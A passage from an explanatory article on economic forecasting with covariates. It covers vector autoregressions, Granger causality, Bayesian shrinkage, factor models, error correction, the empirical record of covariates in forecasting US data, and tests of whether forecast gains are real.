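Feedback has no effect on the first forecast of $y$, because it has to change $x$ first, but by the twelfth month it more than doubles the forecast. This comparison somewhat overstates the error from ignoring feedback. If the innovations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, an analyst who fitted an AR(1) to $x$ alone would estimate a coefficient of 0.86, not 0.8. The twelve-month forecast of $y$ would then be 0.37, which removes more than half of the difference between the forecasts with and without feedback.

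A VAR's prediction intervals also include uncertainty about future $x$, which software for regression with ARIMA errors normally leaves out. The two-month-ahead forecast error in $y$ is the second month's innovation in $y$ plus 0.6 times the first month's innovation in $y$ and 0.3 times the first month's innovation in $x$. If the innovations are uncorrelated with variance 1, the error variance is $1 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 1.45$, of which 0.09 comes from the covariate.

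The same equations show how an unexpected change in one variable affects later forecasts. If $x$ is one unit higher than expected this month, the forecasts of $y$ for the next three months rise by 0.30, 0.42 and 0.45, and the effect then fades. The effect peaks after three months even though the equations use only one lag.

OTexts fits a VAR to the US consumption and income data from the earlier regression example. The AICc selects five lags. The BIC, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily, selects one, but the one-lag model leaves autocorrelation in the consumption residuals. *Multivariate Models*, a set of course notes, lists the coefficients of the five-lag model. If last quarter's income growth was one percentage point higher, forecast consumption growth is 0.11 points higher, with a standard error of 0.05. The regression with ARIMA errors had a larger coefficient, 0.20, but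 it applied to income growth in the same quarter, which a forecaster does not yet know.

### Granger causality

A covariate Granger-causes the target if adding its past values to those of every other series in the model reduces the variance of the one-step forecast error. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, stresses that Granger causality is about prediction. In a VAR, $x$ Granger-causes $y$ if at least one lag of $x$ has a non-zero coefficient in the equation for $y$. The usual test is an F-test of the hypothesis that the coefficients on all lags of $x$ in that equation are zero.

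In the example above, with uncorrelated innovations of variance 1, the best forecast of $y$ from its own past has a mean squared error of 1.19. Adding the past of $x$ reduces this by 16%, to 1.00. Adding the past of $y$ to a forecast of $x$ reduces the error by only 1.5%. With 299 monthly observations, the t-statistic on the feedback coefficient would typically be about 2.5, so a test at the 5% level would miss the feedback about three times in ten.

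A predictor can be statistically significant and still improve forecasts only slightly. *Additional Predictors and The ADL Model*, a chapter of an online econometrics text, regresses US GDP growth from 1962 to 2012 on two lags of itself and two lags of the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The F-test rejects the hypothesis that the spread's coefficients are both zero, with a p-value of 0.013. (The chapter's commentary states this result backwards.) Yet adding the spread lowers the standard error of the regression only from 3.13 to 3.06 percentage points.

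Granger causality also does not show what would happen if someone changed the covariate. Employers advertise online when they plan to hire, so online postings may well Granger-cause official job openings. If a website halved its fees and postings rose as a result, employers would not necessarily have more jobs to fill.

Elvira gives a medical example in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and neither of those affects the other. If the data leave out breathing, one of them may appear to Granger-cause the other. Leaving out a series can also make an indirect effect look direct. If $a$ affects $b$ and $b$ affects $c$, $a$ looks like a direct cause of $c$ when $b$ is left out.

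Studies of money and income showed economists that findings from two series can change when a model includes more variables. Early tests with two series suggested that money led income. According to Kilian and Lütkepohl in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the result weakened when researchers added more variables to the VAR, and it was sensitive to how they removed trends. Omitting a third variable could also hide a relationship between the other two.

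Under stronger assumptions, the absence of Granger causality can help predict what an intervention would do. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (2012) shows that if the model includes a rich enough set of relevant series and $x$ does not Granger-cause $y$, then changing $x$ has no effect on $y$ in the next period. It is hard to be confident that a handful of labour-market indicators is rich enough. For forecasting, though, a covariate that predicts the target is useful whether or not it causes the target to change.

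### The cost in parameters

A VAR with $K$ series and $p$ lags has $K$ equations, each with an intercept and $pK$ slope coefficients, for a total of $K^2p$ slopes. With twenty series and twelve lags, that makes 4,800 slopes and 241 coefficients per equation. Monthly US job openings from December 2000 to October 2026 give 311 observations. The first twelve serve only as lags, which leaves 299 to estimate each equation's 241 coefficients.

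The cost of estimating so many coefficients has a simple formula in an idealised case. If the regressors are normally distributed and independent from month to month, least squares multiplies the one-step mean squared error, compared with knowing the true coefficients, by

$$\frac{(T+1)(T-2)}{T(T-k-2)},$$

where $T$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of slopes per equation. Lagged economic series are not independent over time, so the figures below, for $T=299$, are only a rough guide.

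| Series | Lags | Slopes in the system | Coefficients per equation | Mean squared error relative to known coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 12 | 108 | 37 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 12 | 588 | 85 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 12 | 4,800 | 241 | 5.23 |

Covariates would have to be extremely informative to make up for the last row. The problem is just as severe in real data. In *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) fitted a seven-variable VAR with 13 lags to ten years of monthly US data at a time. Its one-month forecasts of employment had 7.56 times the mean squared error of a random walk with drift. When they shrank the coefficients, the ratio fell to 0.67.

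OTexts recommends keeping the number of series small and choosing the lags by BIC, because the AICc tends to select too many lags for a VAR. Analysts who want to use more series have three main options: shrink the coefficients, combine the covariates into a few factors, or keep only a few coefficients.

### The Minnesota prior

A Bayesian VAR starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each coefficient chosen before the analyst looks at the data. The best known is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman and colleagues developed in Minneapolis. Litterman (1986) explains in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that this prior assumes each series is roughly a random walk. The coefficient on a series' own first lag has a prior mean of 1, and all the other slopes have a prior mean of 0. For growth rates and other series with little persistence, analysts usually set the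 prior mean for the own first lag to 0 as well, according to Chan (2023) in *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*.

The prior standard deviations control how easily the data can move a coefficient away from its mean. In the equation for series $i$, they are

$$\frac{\lambda}{l} \text{ for its own lag } l, \qquad \frac{\theta\lambda}{l}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j} \text{ for lag } l \text{ of another series } j.$$

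The parameter $\lambda$ sets the overall tightness, and smaller values mean more shrinkage. Dividing by $l$ shrinks distant lags more, and a $\theta$ below 1 shrinks other series' lags more than the series' own. The ratio $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$ adjusts for differences in units between series. Each $\sigma$ is the typical size of a surprise in that series, which Litterman estimated from the residuals of a univariate autoregression.

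Litterman used $\theta=0.2$ and got the best overall results with $\lambda=0.2$. An equation for job openings in millions, with surprises of 0.25 million in openings and 0.1 percentage points in the unemployment rate, would have the following prior.

| Coefficient | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Openings, lag 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Openings, lag 12 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Unemployment, lag 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
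| Unemployment, lag 12 | 0 | 0.008 |

The estimate is then a compromise between the prior and the data, weighted by the precision of each. For a single coefficient whose regressor is unrelated to the others, suppose least squares gives 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight on the data is

$$\frac{1/0.10^2}{1/0.10^2 + 1/0.05^2} = 0.2,$$

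so the Bayesian estimate is 0.06. If the standard error were 0.02, the weight would be 0.86 and the estimate 0.26. Strong evidence can therefore override the prior. One way to do the calculation for a whole system is to add artificial observations that agree with the prior and then run least squares as usual.

Litterman argued for the prior on the grounds that including a variable in the ordinary way treats its coefficient as completely unknown, while excluding it treats the coefficient as known to be zero, and economists rarely believe either. He also thought that many series each contain a little useful information, so an equation that gives small weights to many of them should do better than one that relies on two or three. In a test on seven quarterly US series, with 43 coefficients per equation, the prior gave better forecasts than unrestricted least squares for every series at almost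 every horizon.

Bańbura and colleagues found that the prior also works for much larger systems if the analyst tightens it as the number of series grows. They used $\lambda=0.262$ for seven series, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131, choosing each value so that the model fitted past data only as well as an unrestricted three-series VAR. Analysts can instead estimate the tightness from the data, which Chan reports can substantially improve on fixed values.

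### Factors and the lasso

A dynamic factor model assumes that a few unobserved factors drive most of the common movement in a large set of indicators. With one factor $f_t$, indicator $i$ is

$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t},$$

where $\lambda_i$ (unrelated to the prior's $\lambda$) is the indicator's sensitivity to the factor and $e_{i,t}$ is movement specific to that indicator. The factor follows its own autoregression, which makes it possible to forecast.

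Averaging several indicators can measure the factor much more accurately than using any one of them. Suppose each of 20 indicators equals the factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. A single indicator has a correlation of 0.71 with the factor, while the average of all 20 has a correlation of 0.98 because most of the noise cancels out.

Analysts often estimate the factors by principal components. They difference the series where necessary and scale each one to have the same variance. The first factor is the weighted average of the series that accounts for as much of the total variation as possible, and the second does the same for the variation that remains. Bańbura and colleagues describe a factor-augmented VAR, which puts one or three factors into a small VAR with the series of interest. In a forecast of job openings with twelve lags, replacing 19 covariates with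 two factors would reduce the coefficients per equation from 241 to 37.

The drawback is that principal components summarise the indicators without reference to the target. If online postings led job openings and the other 18 covariates did not, most of the useful signal in postings could end up in $e_{i,t}$. An analyst with good reason to expect such a lead could keep postings in the VAR as a separate series. Bańbura and colleagues cite a result by De Mol and co-authors that shrinkage through Bayesian regression tends to pick up the same factors as principal components when many covariates move closely together.

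The lasso shrinks some coefficients exactly to zero. For one equation, it chooses the coefficients $b_1,\dots,b_k$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|b_j|,$$

where $e_t$ is the equation's error and $\lambda$ now sets the size of the penalty. The analyst first scales the covariates to have the same variance, because otherwise the penalty would depend on their units. If the covariates are also uncorrelated with each other, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and a coefficient of 0.04 becomes 0. The Bayesian calculation above would multiply both by 0.2, giving 0.06 and 0.008, so it would keep them both.

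Forecasters usually choose the penalty by testing several values on data not used in the fit, and for time series those data should come after the estimation period. A variant called the group lasso keeps or drops all the lags of a covariate together, so it selects covariates rather than individual lags. When two indicators are nearly the same, the ordinary lasso may keep one and drop the other by chance. This may hardly change the forecasts, but the choice is poor evidence about which indicator matters.

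The lasso works best when only a few coefficients matter, while the Minnesota prior suits cases where many matter a little. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, describe one study that found many small effects in macroeconomic data and another that slightly changed the same prior and found fewer, larger effects. In their own tests on US data, neither type of prior was best for every variable or throughout the period. There is therefore little reason to choose one method before trying both on the series in question.

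### Cointegration and error correction

Differencing prevents spurious regressions, but it can also discard useful information. Two series are cointegrated if each is non-stationary but some linear combination of them is stationary, which means they do not drift far apart even though each can drift without limit.

Let $y$ be the logarithm of job openings and $x$ the logarithm of online postings, scaled so that the two are equal in the long run. Suppose that

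$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -0.2\,(y_{t-1} - x_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t - x_{t-1} = v_t.$$

Postings follow a random walk, and each month openings close a fifth of the gap between their current level and the level that postings imply. If openings are 10% below that implied level, they are forecast to rise 2.0% next month, 1.6% the month after and about 9.3% over a year. This is called an error-correction model because the series corrects past departures from the long-run relationship.

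If $\varepsilon$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the mean squared error for openings is lower than that of a no-change forecast by 18% at one month, 44% at six months and 37% at twelve. In the earlier stationary examples, most of the gain from a covariate had disappeared after six months. Here, knowing the gap helps more at six months than at one because the gap takes months to close.

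A VAR fitted only to the changes leaves out the term in the gap. Its lags show how much the gap has recently widened or narrowed, but not how wide it is. If openings had been 10% too low for longer than the lags cover, the model's inputs would not reflect the shortfall. Chen and Wang point out that this model may still forecast short-run movements well.

For several series, the error-correction form of a VAR is

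$$\Delta z_t = \alpha\beta^{\top} z_{t-1} + \Gamma_1\Delta z_{t-1} + \dots + \Gamma_{p-1}\Delta z_{t-p+1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $z_t$ lists the series and $\Delta$ means the change since the previous period. The columns of $\beta$ define the long-run relationships, $\alpha$ sets how fast each series responds to departures from them, and the $\Gamma$ matrices contain the short-run effects. In the example, $\beta^{\top}z_{t-1}$ is the gap $y_{t-1}-x_{t-1}$, and $\alpha$ is −0.2 for openings and 0 for postings.

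Robert Engle and Clive Granger proposed a two-step estimation method. The analyst first regresses one series on the other in levels and tests whether the residuals are stationary, using critical values designed for this test. If the residuals are stationary, the analyst adds last month's residual to a regression in changes. Søren Johansen later developed improved methods, which are now standard, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*. His approach estimates the whole system together and can find more than one long-run relationship.

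The main danger is that the long-run relationship may change. If employers started advertising a larger share of their vacancies online, the model would keep forecasting a rise in openings to close a gap that was now permanent. A model in changes would adapt sooner. Bańbura and colleagues use a compromise they call "inexact differencing". Their prior pulls a VAR in levels towards a VAR in changes, but the model can still keep a long-run relationship if the data strongly support it.

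### Between one equation and a full system

An autoregressive distributed lag (ADL) model keeps only the target's equation from a VAR. It regresses $y_t$ on its own lags and on lags of the covariates, as in the example with GDP growth and the term spread. With twelve lags of 20 series it would still have 241 coefficients, but the analyst can choose a different number of lags for each series. A one-month-ahead forecast needs no future values of the covariates. For longer horizons, the analyst has to forecast the covariates or fit a separate equation for each horizon.

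A VARX model adds exogenous inputs to a VAR. The main series affect one another, and the extra inputs affect them without feedback. This suits inputs whose future values are known, such as calendar effects. If the input is an economic indicator, the analyst again has to supply its future values.

MIDAS regression, the method in the Reddit study, saves coefficients when the covariate is more frequent than the target. Twenty working days of online postings would need 20 coefficients if each day had its own. MIDAS makes the weights follow a simple curve instead:

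$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\sum_{k=0}^{19} w_k\,x_{t,k} + u_t,$$

where $x_{t,k}$ is the value $k$ days before the latest one and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. If each weight is 0.9 times the weight of the following day, the latest five days get 47% of the total. The data determine how quickly the weights fall, so the equation has three coefficients to estimate instead of 21.

### Regression with ARIMA errors or a VAR?

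| | Regression with ARIMA errors | VAR |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from target to covariate | None | Built in |
| Future covariates | The analyst supplies them | The model forecasts them |
| Sample size | Can work with a short series and a few covariates | Needs a long series, few variables or strong shrinkage |
| Interpretation | $\beta$ is the change in the target that goes with a one-unit change in $x$ | Single coefficients are hard to interpret, so analysts trace the effect of a surprise over time |
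| Scenarios | Insert the assumed path of $x$ | Possible, but correlated innovations need care |

With monthly data, the difference in the number of coefficients is often decisive. A regression for job openings with three indicators, one lag of each and three ARMA terms has ten coefficients, including the constant. A four-series VAR with twelve lags has 49 in each equation. For a short series, a same-month regression with sensible covariate forecasts may be safer than an unrestricted VAR, even if there is some feedback from the forecast series to the covariates.

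Scenarios need more care in a VAR because the innovations in its variables can be correlated. In the two-variable example, suppose $x$ stays at 2 instead of falling to 1.70 next month. If the two innovations are uncorrelated, the forecasts of $y$ for the next three months become 1.20, 1.32 and 1.39. But if they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the surprise of 0.30 in $x$ next month comes, on average, with a surprise of 0.15 in $y$, so the first forecast should be 1.35.

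That adjustment is right for forecasting $y$ after observing $x$ at 2, but it may be wrong for predicting what happens to $y$ if a government holds $x$ at 2, because the correlation may come from something that affects both series. A structural VAR addresses the policy question by adding assumptions about which shocks move which series, for example that employment does not respond to interest rates within the month. Stock and Watson's *Vector Autoregressions* treats forecasting, structural inference and policy analysis as separate tasks.

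The same adjustment is useful for nowcasting. If this month's $x$ comes out before this month's $y$, a VAR's standard one-month forecast of $y$ does not use that $x$, because the equation contains only lags. The analyst can compare the published $x$ with its forecast and revise the forecast of $y$ in line with the correlation between the innovations. A regression with ARIMA errors doesn't need this step, because this month's $x$ is already in the equation.

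## Have covariates improved forecasts of economic series?

Covariates have improved economic forecasts in some studies and worsened them in others. In recent US data, the gains have mostly been at horizons of a few months, and they have been larger for employment and unemployment than for most other series. Single indicators have a poor record because many worked well in one period and badly in the next.

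Most comparisons report an error ratio, which is the covariate model's error divided by that of a univariate benchmark. A ratio below 1 means the covariate model was more accurate. Some papers use mean squared error (MSE) and others use its square root (RMSE). The same improvement looks larger in MSE, where a ratio of 0.81 is equivalent to 0.90 in RMSE.

### Tourism, asset prices and factors

In *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011), univariate methods forecast tourism more accurately than methods with covariates, even though incomes and exchange rates plausibly affect how much people travel. The comparison used 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. The univariate methods included ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and the methods with covariates included dynamic regression, autoregressive distributed lag models and VARs. For yearly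 data, even a naive forecast was hard to beat. Other researchers cannot easily find out why the covariates helped so little, because the covariate data are not available for re-use (Free Range Stats, *Tourism competition data*, 2016).

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, came closer to isolating what a covariate adds. They forecast output growth and inflation in seven rich countries with an autoregression, then repeated the forecasts, each time adding lags of a single covariate. They had up to 43 indicators per country, mostly asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. They estimated the coefficients for each forecast only from earlier data, and scored the forecasts for 1971–84 and 1985–99 separately.

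The best-known indicator was the term spread, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. Adding it to an autoregression for US GDP growth over the next four quarters reduced the mean squared forecast error to 0.48 times the autoregression's in 1971–84, but raised it to 2.51 times in 1985–99.

The ratio of mean squared errors rose because the autoregression became much more accurate as the economy became steadier. Its RMSE fell from 3.19 percentage points in the earlier period to 1.31 in the later one. Multiplying these figures by the square roots of the ratios gives the term-spread model an RMSE of 2.2 points in the earlier period and 2.1 in the later one. The term-spread model's errors hardly shrank because it kept predicting swings in growth that no longer occurred.

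Other asset prices were just as unreliable. The table covers 211 combinations of asset price, country and target, again four quarters ahead.

| Beat the autoregression in | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 10% | 6% |
| 1971–84 only | 21% | 18% |
| 1985–99 only | 16% | 29% |
| Neither period | 53% | 46% |

For output, 31% of the combinations beat the autoregression in 1971–84 and 26% did so in 1985–99. If success in the two periods were unrelated, about 8% would have beaten it in both, and 10% did. Choosing an indicator in 1985 for its past record would therefore have worked little better than choosing one at random.

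An earlier paper, Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), had better results with many indicators at once. It summarised 215 monthly US series by a few factors and used them to forecast from 1970 to 1998. At 12 months, the ratio of the factor forecasts' mean squared error to that of an autoregression was 0.57 for industrial production, 0.48 for manufacturing and trade sales, 0.77 for personal income and 0.91 for payroll employment. A three-variable VAR gave almost no improvement on the autoregression for any of these series, and was slightly worse for employment, with a ratio of 1.05.

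These ratios have standard errors of 0.27 for industrial production and 0.13 for employment, so the employment gain could easily be due to chance. The forecasts also used the revised data available in May 1999, which forecasters did not have in 1970.

### Real-time US data since 1999

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, ran a stricter test on 123 monthly US series. At each date from August 1999 to December 2024, they made forecasts using only the data vintage published by then. They compared each forecast with the figure published about six months after the month being forecast, and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. The benchmark was an AR(1), usually fitted to monthly changes or growth rates. The two multivariate models were a Bayesian VAR containing all the available series and a factor model.

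The Bayesian VAR beat the AR(1) for 53% of the series one month ahead, but for only 17% at twelve months. The table shows RMSE ratios, with medians for the groups of series.

| Target | Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 123 series | Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| | Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Labour-market series | Bayesian VAR | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 1.038 |
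| | Factor model | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 1.001 |
| Payroll employment | Bayesian VAR | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 1.042 |
| | Factor model | 0.873 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 1.022 |
| Unemployment rate | Bayesian VAR | 0.814 | 0.969 | 1.002 | 1.046 |
| | Factor model | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 1.001 |

For a typical series, adding more than a hundred covariates reduced the forecast error by 1% or 2% at one month and did not reduce it from three months on. Covariates helped more with labour-market series. The largest gains were for payroll employment and unemployment at one month, but these disappeared by twelve months. For the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate, the two multivariate models both had one-month errors more than 50% larger than the AR(1)'s.

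Not all of the payroll gain comes from covariates. The Bayesian VAR uses six lags of every series, including the target, while the benchmark uses one. Suppose, for illustration, that payroll growth is the sum of a persistent component with an AR coefficient of 0.95 and white noise of equal variance. A forecast from the target's last six values alone would then have an RMSE 8% lower than an AR(1) forecast, which is more than half of the 14.5% gain in the table. A clean test would compare two models that differ only in their covariates, with the same lags of the target and fitted to the same vintages.

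MACROCAST, the small pretrained forecaster that is the paper's main subject, beat the AR(1) for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, but usually not by much, with a median ratio of 0.971 at one month and 0.995 at twelve. Payroll employment was again the exception, with ratios of 0.747 at one month and 0.900 at twelve. For unemployment at one month, MACROCAST's ratio was only 0.958, and the Bayesian VAR was clearly better. MACROCAST differs from the AR(1) in its equations, training and inputs, so these results do not show how much the covariates contributed.

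Carriero and colleagues also summarise two related studies of US data. In their earlier comparison (2025), a hybrid of econometric and pretrained methods consistently outperformed either kind alone. Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) compared Chronos-2, a larger pretrained model, with Bayesian VARs with small, medium and large sets of variables. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, especially during crises.

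The twelve-month results from 2002 and 2026 differ partly because the papers forecast different things. The 2002 paper forecast average growth over the next twelve months, which includes the first few months, when covariates help most. The 2026 paper forecast growth in the twelfth month alone. Forecasting the number of job openings a year from now is more like the 2002 task, because that number depends on growth in every month until then.

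### Why significant covariates often fail later

In the 2003 study, the Granger causality test was significant at the 5% level for 44% of all the predictors of output growth, including those that were not asset prices, but only 12% of the predictors improved two-quarter forecasts in both periods. Predictors that passed the test were no more likely than the rest to forecast well in both periods.

One reason covariates can fail to improve forecasts is that their relationships with the series change. Suppose a covariate has a coefficient of 0.5 for 100 months and then 0 for the next 100, and the covariate and the noise both have a variance of 1. A regression on all 200 months gives a coefficient of about 0.25 and a t-statistic of about 3.4, which looks like strong evidence. But the true coefficient is now 0, so using 0.25 makes the mean squared error of the next forecast 6% higher than leaving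 the covariate out.

Stock and Watson tested for such changes by trying every possible break date and keeping the largest statistic. The test rejected stable coefficients in 71% of the equations that used asset prices to predict output and in 78% of those for inflation. To check whether chance alone could make the ratios differ so much between the two periods, they simulated 5,000 pairs of series whose relationships never changed and calculated the change in the ratio for each pair. The middle half of these changes spanned a range of 0.12, compared with 0.34 in the real data.

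Forecasters can try to adapt by using only recent data or by letting the coefficients drift. Chen and Wang distinguish methods for sudden breaks, which estimate when the coefficients changed, from methods for gradual drift. Either way, the model has less data for each set of coefficients. In the example above, a regression on the last 100 months would give the right coefficient on average, but its standard error would be about 40% larger than with 200 months. According to Stock and Watson, neither shorter samples nor drifting coefficients seemed to produce useful forecasts with small models of the US economy, because the extra noise often outweighed the gain from adapting.

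Selecting covariates from many candidates adds to the problem. The 2003 study had up to 73 candidate predictors per country, counting different versions of the same series. If a forecaster tested 73 useless, mutually unrelated covariates at the 5% level, three or four would appear significant on average, and there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. The most significant would typically have a t-statistic of about 2.6.

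Choosing a model by out-of-sample accuracy does not solve this if the choice and the final score come from the same period. In the 2002 paper on factors, a model based on eleven leading indicators, including newspaper help-wanted advertising, had a mean squared error 0.75 times the autoregression's for employment six months ahead. Stock and Watson warn that this overstates what the model could have achieved, because they and others had chosen the indicators partly for their performance over the previous two decades. The choice of how many factors to use raises the same problem. For employment 12 months ahead, a model with two factors had an error 0.77 times the autoregression's, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that two was the right number. The versions that chose the number automatically had ratios of 0.91 and 0.99.

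Estimation error can also make forecasts worse when a weak covariate is added, as it did in the VAR calculations. If the relationship is stable, adding one covariate improves the forecasts on average only when its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of the estimate. A covariate with a t-statistic of 3 will therefore usually improve them.

Finally, some significant covariates contain only information already in the target's past. A regression of next year's inflation on the term spread may show a strong relationship because the spread is related to current inflation, which predicts future inflation. When Stock and Watson included past inflation in the equation, the spread added little in most countries. They suggest that earlier studies found the spread useful because those studies left out lagged inflation.

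### Where the gains recur

Covariates tend to help more at short horizons. The labour-market results above fit this pattern, and *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* found that factors improved short-horizon forecasts of output and investment growth but did not extend the longest horizon at which forecasts had any value. The 2002 paper is an exception, since its factor model still had a ratio of 0.82 for employment at 24 months. However, it used revised data and covered a period with larger economic swings.

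The gains at short horizons might be larger with more timely data. Carriero and colleagues used data only up to the end of the previous month, so a forecast for June could not use anything from June, even though interest rates, share prices and weekly claims for unemployment benefits would have been partly available. Their test therefore provides little evidence about the advantage of an indicator that is published before the target.

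Internet searches are one such indicator, because the data are available almost at once. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2017), in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment*, compared an index of job searches on Google with claims for unemployment benefits, surveys and a measure of policy uncertainty. Models using Google searches beat most of the others and did relatively better at longer horizons. Their quarterly forecasts were also more accurate than those from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches*, from the Finnish research institute ETLA, found modest improvements, only in short-term forecasts and only in some periods.

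The two studies disagree about long horizons, though perhaps less than it seems. D'Amuri and Marcucci compared Google searches with other indicators, and an indicator can gain an advantage over others at long horizons simply because their forecasts lose accuracy faster.

D'Amuri and Marcucci found that forecasts using Google searches did particularly well at the start of the 2007–09 recession. A covariate should help most at turning points, because a univariate forecast cannot predict a downturn until the target itself has begun to weaken. Similarly, MACROCAST's advantage over the AR(1) for employment and unemployment came mostly around the 2001 recession and, above all, in 2008–09. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calmer mid-2000s and 2016–19, and it forecast unemployment more accurately than MACROCAST in 2022–24.

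This evidence is limited because turning points are rare. The MACROCAST test covered 25 years but left out the first half of 2020, so it includes only two recessions. An average over the whole period can also mislead someone choosing a model. If nearly all the gain came in 2008–09, the covariates may add nothing for years and then be valuable for a few months. Whether they are worth including depends on how much harm missing a downturn would do.

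The most dependable gains in the 2003 study came from combining forecasts. Stock and Watson took the forecasts from all the single-covariate models, dropped the highest and the lowest, and averaged the rest. The combined forecasts of consumer price inflation beat the autoregression in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied in the other. For US industrial production eight quarters ahead, combining the asset-price forecasts gave a mean squared error 0.55 times that of the autoregression in 1971–84 and 0.90 times in 1985–99. For US GDP growth four quarters ahead, however, the ratio rose from 0.76 in the first period to 1.01 in the second, when combining no longer improved on the autoregression.

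An average of forecasts from covariate models can be more accurate than an autoregression even when each forecast alone is less accurate. Suppose the unpredictable part of the target has a variance of 1 and the autoregression's avoidable errors have a variance of 0.2, so its mean squared error is 1.2. Suppose each of 20 covariate models makes avoidable errors with a variance of 0.5, for a mean squared error of 1.5. If the models' avoidable errors are independent, averaging the 20 forecasts reduces that variance to $0.5/20 = 0.025$, and the combined forecast has a mean squared error of 1.025.

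This depends on the models failing at different times. If the correlation between their avoidable errors is 0.5, the average still has an avoidable variance of 0.26, and the combined forecast loses. In the 2003 study, combining worked less well when every model also included the term spread (for output) or a measure of spare capacity (for inflation). Stock and Watson think this was because the shared covariate made the models err at the same time.

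The combined forecasts used equal weights. Weights estimated from past performance often do worse, although in theory they should do better. The likely reasons are that the estimates are noisy and the best weights change.

### Testing whether a gain is real

A covariate model can beat the benchmark by luck. The standard test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, starts from the difference in squared errors for each forecast,

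$$d_t = e_{0,t}^2 - e_{1,t}^2,$$

where $e_0$ is the benchmark's error and $e_1$ is the covariate model's. The test statistic is the average of $d_t$ divided by its standard error. If it exceeds 1.645, a one-sided test at the 5% level concludes that the covariate model is more accurate. Forecasts made several months ahead have overlapping errors, so the standard error has to allow for autocorrelation.

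Small gains are hard to detect. Suppose adding a covariate cuts the mean squared error by 5%, and the errors of the two models have a correlation of 0.9. With 300 months of independent, normally distributed errors, the t-statistic for the difference in mean squared error would typically be about 1.0. Reaching 1.645, the 5% critical value for a one-sided test, would typically take more than 60 years of monthly forecasts. In the MACROCAST study, which had about 300 forecast dates, the Bayesian VAR's and the factor model's gains in forecasting payrolls one month ahead were significant at the 1% level. Their gains three months ahead, 7% and 9%, were not significant even at the 10% level.

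The Diebold-Mariano test is harder to interpret when one model contains the other, as when an analyst adds a covariate to an autoregression. If the covariate is useless, its true coefficient is zero and the two models are the same. Estimating that coefficient adds error, so the larger model's forecasts will be slightly worse on average. The test statistic then tends to be negative, and the test detects useful covariates less often than it should.

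Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Suppose the target is pure noise, $y_t = \varepsilon_t$, the benchmark forecast is zero and the covariate model forecasts $\hat{b}x_t$, where $\hat{b}$ comes from earlier data. The difference in squared errors is

$$\varepsilon_t^2 - (\varepsilon_t - \hat{b}x_t)^2 = 2\varepsilon_t\hat{b}x_t - \hat{b}^2x_t^2.$$

The term $2\varepsilon_t\hat{b}x_t$ averages zero, but $-\hat{b}^2x_t^2$ is always negative or zero. It equals minus the squared gap between the two forecasts, which the analyst can calculate. Clark and West therefore add the squared gap back:

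$$f_t = e_{0,t}^2 - e_{1,t}^2 + (\hat{y}_{0,t} - \hat{y}_{1,t})^2.$$

The analyst then divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and compares the result with 1.645, as before.

However, the corrected test can be significant even when the covariate model forecasts worse than the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has a mean squared error of 1.00, the covariate model has 1.01 and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.04. The average of $f_t$ is then 0.03. With a standard error of 0.015, the statistic is 2.0, which is significant. The covariate has some predictive content, but adding it made the forecasts worse because its coefficient was too poorly estimated. The Clark-West test would suit a researcher studying whether postings lead job openings, while a forecaster choosing between the models would care more about the ratio of their mean squared errors, 1.01.

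Stock and Watson used an alternative method from Clark and McCracken that simulates critical values for the error ratio itself. With four lags in each model, the ratio had to be below a cutoff of about 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the series, to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the improvements in inflation forecasts were significant. These gains were real in the period where they occurred, but many disappeared in the other period, which a test of past accuracy cannot rule out.

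Carriero and colleagues used the Diebold-Mariano test even when one model contained the other, because they considered it conservative. They ran it on 123 series at each horizon. If a model were exactly as accurate as the AR(1), about twelve series would pass at the 10% level by chance, so a single significant series is weak evidence.

### How the future leaks into a test

A forecast test is fair only if the model uses no information from after the forecast date. Using such information is called leakage, and it usually makes the more complicated model look better because that model has more ways to use the extra information.

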